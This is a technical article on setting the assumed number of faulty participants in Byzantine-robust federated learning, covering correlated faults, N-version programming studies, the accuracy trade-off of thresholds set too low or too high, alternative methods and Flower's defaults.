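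The probability that this happens at least once in 10,000 rounds is 63%, compared with the 0.65% calculated for f̂ = 8. But the shared fault raises the average fault rate of the 17 participants only from 2% to 2.005%, so an operator who measures each participant separately would not notice it.

To keep the total risk below 1%, the shared fault would have to occur less than once in about 2.9 million rounds. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 8.7 million rounds without a joint failure, or five and a half years at 20 seconds per round.

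In a sampled system, a shared fault raises the proportion of faulty participants in the population from which the server draws. Suppose 15 of 150 participants are attackers and a new software release breaks 45 others, so 60 participants, or 40%, are faulty. If the server samples 26 participants with f̂ = 11, the chance that the next round includes more than 11 faulty participants is about 31%. If the release stays in use for ten rounds, the chance that at least one round exceeds this threshold is 98%. With updates from all 150 participants, a rule could still tolerate the 60 faults if the operator had set f̂ that high.

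Frank and colleagues find that faults cluster around software updates, sudden changes in workload and newly discovered security holes. Hardware can also fail together, as when disks exposed to similar vibration or temperature show similar patterns of failure. The researchers' own calculations for Raft still assume independent faults, which they describe as a simplification, so the 99.97% figure has the same problem.

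### Do separately written programs fail independently?

One remedy is to give participants different software. Engineers of safety-critical systems applied the same idea in N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system adopts the majority's answer. If the versions failed independently, the majority would rarely be wrong.

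Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another. Before the main experiment, every version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

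The researchers then ran all the versions on one million more random tests and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly checked program. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often. In two tests, eight versions failed at once, which would practically never happen if failures were independent.

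The shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson examined did not come from the specification. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180 degrees. The joint failures involved versions from both universities, so they did not come from one class or teacher. The researchers suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, leading different people to make the same mistake.

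The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism misdescribed their work. They had claimed only that a system of separate versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that separate versions are useless. The tenfold excess is specific to these programs, so it isn't a general correction factor.

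Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the failure rates required of very high-reliability systems. The five and a half years in the earlier example illustrate the difficulty even for a much less demanding target.

Cost used to be another obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. But if the same model writes all the versions, they may contain the same mistakes.

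### Count by shared cause

A safer calculation starts with causes and asks how many participants each one could affect. The main candidates are:

- **Software.** Participants with the same version of the training program, driver or data-processing code.
- **Hardware.** Participants with chips from the same batch or of the same design.
- **Location.** Participants that share a power supply, cooling system or network.
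- **Operator.** Participants under the same administrator or using the same configuration file.

The operator estimates how often each cause occurs. The operator then adds the participants it affects to the attackers and the participants with independent accidental faults, counting each participant once.

Suppose the 17 non-attackers run several software versions. Each version fails once in 10,000 rounds on average, and when it does, every participant running it fails too. Each participant also still has an independent 2% fault rate. The table shows the risk for f̂ = 9, the highest possible setting.

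| How the 17 participants share software | Chance of exceeding f̂ = 9 in 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| No shared failures | 0.02% |
| Six groups of two or three | 0.1% |
| Four groups of four or five | 2.9% |
| One group of eight, the rest separate | 63% |

When a group of five fails, for example, eight participants are faulty, including the attackers. The threshold then allows one more fault, and the chance that two or more of the other 12 participants fail in the same round is 2.3%. Six small groups meet the 1% limit only with f̂ = 9. With f̂ = 8, the risk would be about 2%.

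These figures assume that different versions fail independently, which the experiment by Knight and Leveson makes doubtful. If two versions use the same library, the operator should also count the library as a cause that affects both groups. Participants with the same software can still receive updates at different times. If the operator installs each release on two or three machines and checks their results before updating the rest, a new bug that shows up during the check will affect only those machines.

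Attackers also exploit shared causes. Frank and colleagues point out that a newly discovered flaw in a type of secure processor can expose every machine that uses that processor. Shared control of machines creates a similar risk. Suppose five companies contribute four servers each to a system of 20. One stolen administrator password could make four servers Byzantine. If the operator expects three attackers and each could take over one company's servers, the threshold would have to cover 12 servers, which is impossible. With ten companies contributing two servers each, three such attackers would control only six.

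## The cost of a threshold set too low or too high

The system of 20 participants with three attackers needed f̂ = 8 to cover the worst rounds of a long run. But in 71% of rounds nobody has an accident, so only the three attackers are faulty. The operator therefore needs to know what drawbacks a setting of 8 has in ordinary rounds, and how much harm a lower setting could do.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analyze the worst case for thresholds set too low and too high. If the threshold f̂ is below the true number of Byzantine clients f, the error can be unbounded. If f̂ is at or above f, the error stays bounded, but the best possible κ grows with f̂.

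### When the threshold is too low

The proof for a low setting uses the trimmed mean. Suppose the n − f honest participants all send 0 and the f Byzantine ones all send 1. The honest values have no spread, so a rule that tolerates f faults must return exactly 0. If f̂ is less than f, the trimmed mean removes only f̂ of the 1s and returns

(f − f̂)/(n − 2f̂).

With 20 participants, f = 4 and f̂ = 3, the output is 1/14. No κ allows even this small error, because κ multiplies a spread of zero. If the Byzantine participants sent 14 million instead of 1, the output would be a million.

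This proof doesn't show that every rule fails. The coordinate-wise median makes no use of f̂, so a low estimate can't harm it.

Chen and colleagues also construct a training run that never converges. Every honest participant has the loss θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0, and the Byzantine participants send larger values in each round. With f = 4 and f̂ = 3, θ exceeds 700 after 10,000 rounds.

In this construction, the faults both grow without limit and exceed the threshold in every round, which few accidents do. Suppose instead that the four faulty participants have a bug and always send a gradient of −1,000. The trimmed mean with f̂ = 3 keeps one of these values and 13 honest ones, so training settles where they cancel, at θ = 77, which gives a bad model but a finite error.

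If the fourth participant has the bug in only one round, the harm is smaller still. With a learning rate of 0.01, that round moves the model by 0.71, and each later round removes 1% of the error. A neural network may not recover so easily, because its loss isn't a simple bowl and one very long step can undo much of its training.

### When the threshold is too high

A rule that tolerates f̂ faults also tolerates any smaller number f with the same κ. The rule's output is close to the mean of every group of n − f̂ participants within a larger group of n − f. The average of those means is the mean of the larger group, so the output is close to that mean too.

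However, a rule with a high setting can't take full advantage of having few faults. Suppose 20 participants include three Byzantine ones and f̂ = 8. Twelve participants send 0 and eight send 1. The rule must return 0, because the eight could all be faulty. But the three Byzantine participants may be among those that sent 0, leaving nine honest 0s and eight honest 1s. The honest mean is then 8/17, so the squared error is 64/289. The average squared spread of the honest values is 72/289, so κ must be at least 64/72, or about 0.89.

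The same steps with general numbers give

κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂).

At f̂ = f, this is the lower bound f/(n − 2f) from the first section. The table shows the bound for 20 participants.

| f̂ | Nobody faulty | Three faulty | f̂ faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 2.0 |
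| 9 | 0.82 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

With three faulty participants, raising f̂ from 3 to 8 makes the bound on κ about four times as large. The floor on the squared gradient norm is proportional to κ, so the final gradient norm could be about twice as large. Most of this increase occurs even in rounds without accidents.

Chen and colleagues prove that training can end this badly. In their example, all participants follow the instructions, including the Byzantine ones. With the numbers above, eight honest participants have losses that are lowest at −1, and the other nine at 0. The average honest loss is lowest at −0.47, but training either ends at 0 or, with an unsuitable learning rate, fails to converge. The error comes entirely from a rule that treats eight honest participants as possible faults.

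Krum combined with nearest-neighbour mixing provably has a κ of at most 84 times the lower bound. The best κ therefore grows as f̂/(n − f − f̂), up to a constant factor, but the constant is too large for the upper bound to predict κ precisely. At f = f̂ = 3, the upper bound is 18, while the older bound for the trimmed mean is 1.6.

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, show that the worst-case error without faults increases with the number of faults a rule can tolerate. Chen and colleagues report that when nobody is faulty, the trimmed mean has a κ of exactly f̂/(n − f̂), the lowest possible value. For this rule, the "nobody faulty" column gives the actual worst case.

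### What the choice did to accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested the trade-off by training a neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They divided 50,000 images equally among 16 participants and used the trimmed mean with every setting from 0 to 7. They tested each setting with no faulty participants and with four that sent random noise in every round. The table shows the percentage of test images that the final model classified correctly. Random guessing would give 10%.

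| f̂ | Very uneven data, no faults | Very uneven data, four faulty | Nearly even data, no faults | Nearly even data, four faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 80.2 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 12.9 | 79.5 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 9.2 | 79.6 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 11.5 | 78.3 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 54.6 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 49.8 | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| 6 | 45.3 | 47.7 | 77.9 | 74.4 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 43.7 | 77.9 | 74.0 |

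With four faulty participants, setting the threshold f̂ one too low ruined the model whether the data were very uneven or nearly even. Setting it three too high lowered performance by 11 points with very uneven data and by only two with nearly even data. When nobody was faulty and the data were very uneven, even f̂ = 2 lowered performance by 13 points. The researchers give one figure per setting, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

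Random noise resembles a corrupted message or a broken chip more than a planned attack. It also makes a low setting look safer than it would be against a fault that always shifts values in the same direction. If the noise is much larger than the honest values, each faulty value is equally likely to fall above or below them. With f̂ = 3, a faulty value survives trimming only if all four faulty values fall on the same side, which happens in one coordinate in eight. With f̂ = 2, at least one survives in five coordinates in eight. This may explain why accuracy with nearly even data reached 25.7% at f̂ = 3 but not at f̂ = 2. If a shared bug made all four values too high, at least one would survive in every coordinate at either setting.

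With very uneven data and f̂ = 4, the model was more accurate with four faulty participants than with none, although the worst-case bound is higher with four. When the faulty values lie at the extremes, trimming removes them instead of honest values. An attacker who imitated an honest participant would not provide this benefit.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose an operator of this system knows that either nobody will be faulty or the same four participants will be faulty throughout, and wants the highest accuracy on average. With very uneven data, f̂ = 4 is better than plain averaging if the probability of the four faults is above 28%. With nearly even data, that probability only has to be above 3.4%. Guarding against faults therefore sacrifices much less accuracy when participants have similar data.

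The average gives every lost point of accuracy equal weight, but a model with 10% accuracy is useless. An operator who can't repeat the training should guard against failure even at lower probabilities than these. One who tests the model before using it may accept more risk, since a failure this complete is easy to notice and wastes only computing time.

When accidents exceed the threshold only occasionally, the size of the fault matters as much as its frequency. In the system of 20 participants with three attackers, f̂ = 5 would be too low in about 44 of 10,000 rounds. Suppose the honest participants send 1 and the server rejects anything above 10 or below −10. If six participants are faulty, the trimmed mean with f̂ = 5 keeps at most one bad value and returns a value between −0.1 and 1.9. At worst, such a round wastes a step or makes it nearly twice as long. In exchange, the lowest possible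 κ with three faults falls from 0.89 to 0.42 in all the other rounds.

The theorems on robust rules don't cover this reasoning, because they set no limit on the size of a fault. To rely on it, an operator would need a reliable range check and a learning rate small enough for 44 bad steps to do little harm. If a failure would be very damaging, f̂ = 8 remains the safer choice.

Wrong labels can be an exception. Where Peng and colleagues found plain averaging better than robust rules, setting f̂ = 0 is better even though some participants are faulty, because it amounts to plain averaging.

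### Methods that do not ask for f̂

The trade-off also applies to methods that have no setting for the number of faults. A rule that tolerates nine faults among 20 participants must return 0 whenever 11 participants send 0. The lower-bound proof then applies with f̂ = 9, so κ is at least 1.1 with three faulty participants and at least 0.82 with none.

A rule that estimates f from the updates has the same problem, because it can't distinguish nine faulty participants from nine honest ones with unusual patients. A method can do better only with additional information, such as a limit on how much honest updates differ.

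The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median assume only that a majority is honest, so they always have the drawbacks of the highest threshold. Chen and colleagues list the values of κ that Yang and colleagues proved for the case without faults. For 20 participants, κ is 0.82 for the coordinate-wise median and 1 for the geometric median, compared with 0.18 for the trimmed mean at f̂ = 3. When the data are similar and there is little noise, the honest updates are close together, so this difference matters little.

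*RSA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018) uses a penalty in place of a threshold. Each participant trains its own copy of the model, and the penalty, λ, draws the copies towards the server's model. The server uses only whether each participant's value is higher or lower than its own, so in each coordinate a participant can change the direction of the server's step by at most λ, whether its value is off by 4 or by 1,000. With λ = 0.07, three faulty participants together can change it by at most 0.21.

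The operator has to choose λ instead of f̂. For the honest copies to agree at the best shared model, λ must be at least the largest entry in any honest participant's average gradient there. More uneven data therefore require a larger λ. But the error bound Li and colleagues prove includes a term of order λ²f², so a larger λ also gives faulty participants more influence. Their theory requires strongly convex losses.

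The method's formula doesn't include f, but knowing f may help with tuning. In tests with 20 participants and an attack that sent reversed, enlarged messages, the researchers used λ = 0.07 for four Byzantine participants and 0.01 for eight, and the learning rates also differed. For two other attacks, they used the same λ with four Byzantine participants as with eight.

RSA did best on very uneven data. Each pair of participants held the images of one handwritten digit. Eight Byzantine participants sent copies of one honest participant's message, as a software bug might, instead of using their own data. This left out four digits, so the best possible accuracy was about 60%. RSA came close to that limit, while Krum and both medians failed.

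*Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives* (Murata, Niwa and colleagues, 2024) proposes Momentum Screening, which uses a distance τ in place of a fault threshold. The server keeps an update if at least half of all updates, counting the update itself, lie within τ of it, and then averages those it kept. If the updates are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1,000 and τ is 0.5, the server removes only 1,000 and gets an average of 1.0.

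Choosing τ requires a limit on how far any honest gradient can be from the honest mean, and an estimate of the gradient noise. In the earlier example, three of the 20 honest hospitals treat a rare disease and send 1, while the others send 0. The server discards the three if τ = 0.5, but keeps them and returns the correct mean, 0.15, if τ = 2. If the three were attackers, however, τ = 2 would let them send 2 and move the average to 0.3.

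Under this stronger assumption, Murata and colleagues prove an error of order (f/n)² times the square of the largest honest distance. Earlier methods had an error of order f/n times the average squared distance. With three faulty participants out of 20, the new expression is smaller if the ratio of the largest distance to the square root of the average squared distance is below 2.6. The researchers measured ratios of roughly 1 to 3 for several neural networks, so the method could do better or worse than earlier ones. One hospital with very unusual data would raise the ratio and make the method less attractive.

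Centred clipping starts from a guess at the right answer, usually the previous round's output, and limits how far each update can pull the result away from it. The theoretical value of this limit depends on f, so the limit doesn't replace f̂. According to Murata and colleagues, it should be proportional to 1/√(f/n), though the theory covers only values of f/n up to 10%. An operator who expects twice as many faults should therefore make the limit 29% smaller. The adaptive clipping method of Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, described earlier, also uses f to decide how many gradients to shorten.

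A server could instead set the limit from the updates themselves, for example at the length that 80% of them don't exceed. With 20 participants, four faulty ones can't raise that limit above the longest honest update, but five can, so choosing 80% amounts to setting f̂ = 4. Updates shortened to the limit also stay in the average, so they still have some influence.

**Estimating the number of attackers.** Yang and Imam (2025) propose ArKrum, a version of Krum for operators who don't know how many participants are malicious. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a server that chooses among several defences as training proceeds. The paper also introduces a stronger attack, Trapsetter, and advises against treating existing defences as secure. An operator should check what any such method assumes about honest updates before relying on it, because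 no method can infer f from the updates alone.

### What software sets by default

An operator may never choose f̂, because the software already has a default value. Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, offers several robust rules with different defaults. In Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*, the defaults are zero malicious participants and one update kept per round, which makes the rule the same as ordinary Krum.

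With 20 participants and f̂ = 0, the original version of Krum compares each update with 18 of the other 19, so one wildly wrong update has no effect on the honest scores. The setting fails against attackers who cooperate. Suppose 17 honest participants send 0, two attackers send 1,000 and a third sends 100. The score of an honest update is

100² + 1,000² = 1,010,000,

while the score of the third attacker is

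17 × 100² + 900² = 980,000.

Krum picks the update with the lowest score, so it outputs 100. With f̂ = 3, it would have compared each update with only 15 neighbours, given the honest updates a score of zero and returned 0.

A user who keeps these defaults also accepts much of the downside of robustness. The server uses one participant's update and discards the other 19, so it loses the noise reduction that averaging would provide. If the participants' data differ, the chosen update may represent only some of them.

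The trimmed mean has a more protective default. Flower's *FedTrimmedAvg* removes a fraction beta of the values from each end, and beta is 0.2 by default. With 20 participants, this removes four values from each end, so f̂ = 4. That covers the three attackers and one accident, but a long run needs room for more accidents.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues had 16 participants, and 20% of 16 is 3.2. If the software rounded this down to three, the default would have lost 14 points on very uneven data without faults and would still have failed with four faulty participants.

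A threshold set as a fraction of replies also tolerates fewer faults when replies are missing. One version of Flower accepts rounds with failures by default. With a 20% threshold, 20 replies can include four hidden faults. If five honest participants fail to reply, the limit for the remaining 15 is three, and the same four faults exceed it. An operator should therefore calculate beta from the smallest number of replies the server will accept. In the newer version, the default minimum for a training round is two participants, and no rule can tolerate a fault with only two replies.

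These rules build on FedAvg, Flower's ordinary weighted average, which is as vulnerable as any other average. By default, it weights each participant by the number of examples they report, and that number can also be wrong. If 19 participants report 1,000 examples each and the twentieth reports a million by mistake, the twentieth gets 98% of the weight.

### Signs of a wrong threshold

The server has every update in a round, so it can calculate the trimmed mean for several values of f̂ without asking participants for more work. The table shows two cases with 20 participants. In the first, 16 send 1 and four send 1,000 because of a units bug. In the second, all are honest, and 17 send 0 while three send 1.

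| f̂ | Output with four units bugs | Output with three unusual hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200.8 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 167.5 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 125.9 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 72.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 |

A sharp change between the current f̂ and the next higher value suggests that the setting is too low. However, the second column has a similar but smaller pattern, so the operator still has to find out why some participants differ. Repeating a calculation on another machine or checking a sample of records may reveal the reason.

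The test can also miss faults. If two of the four unit errors had made the values too low instead of too high, the output would already look normal at f̂ = 2. An operator who then lowered the threshold to 2 would be unprepared for a round in which all four errors were in the same direction. Attackers who stay close to the honest values may cause no sharp change.

Sudden jumps in the training loss, or accuracy no better than guessing, also suggest that f̂ is too low. A smooth loss curve doesn't rule this out, since training in the earlier example settled smoothly at θ = 77 instead of 0. The operator should therefore test the model on data with labels known to be correct.

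If f̂ is too high, training usually works but stops improving too early, and the model does much worse for some honest participants than for others. To check for this, the operator can ask participants to report the model's loss on their own data. The threshold is probably excluding good data if the server keeps discarding updates from the same hospital, the model's loss on that hospital's data stays high, and a check of the hospital's records finds nothing wrong.

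An operator can't tell from low accuracy alone whether the threshold is too low or too high, but a short trial with trusted participants can distinguish the two. Running the trial without faults at several values of f̂ measures how much accuracy a high setting loses, as in the fault-free columns of the CIFAR-10 experiment. The operator can then introduce known faults, including several that push in the same direction, and find the setting at which training begins to fail. The trial participants need data as uneven as in the real system, because a trial on evenly mixed data would show almost no accuracy loss from a high threshold.
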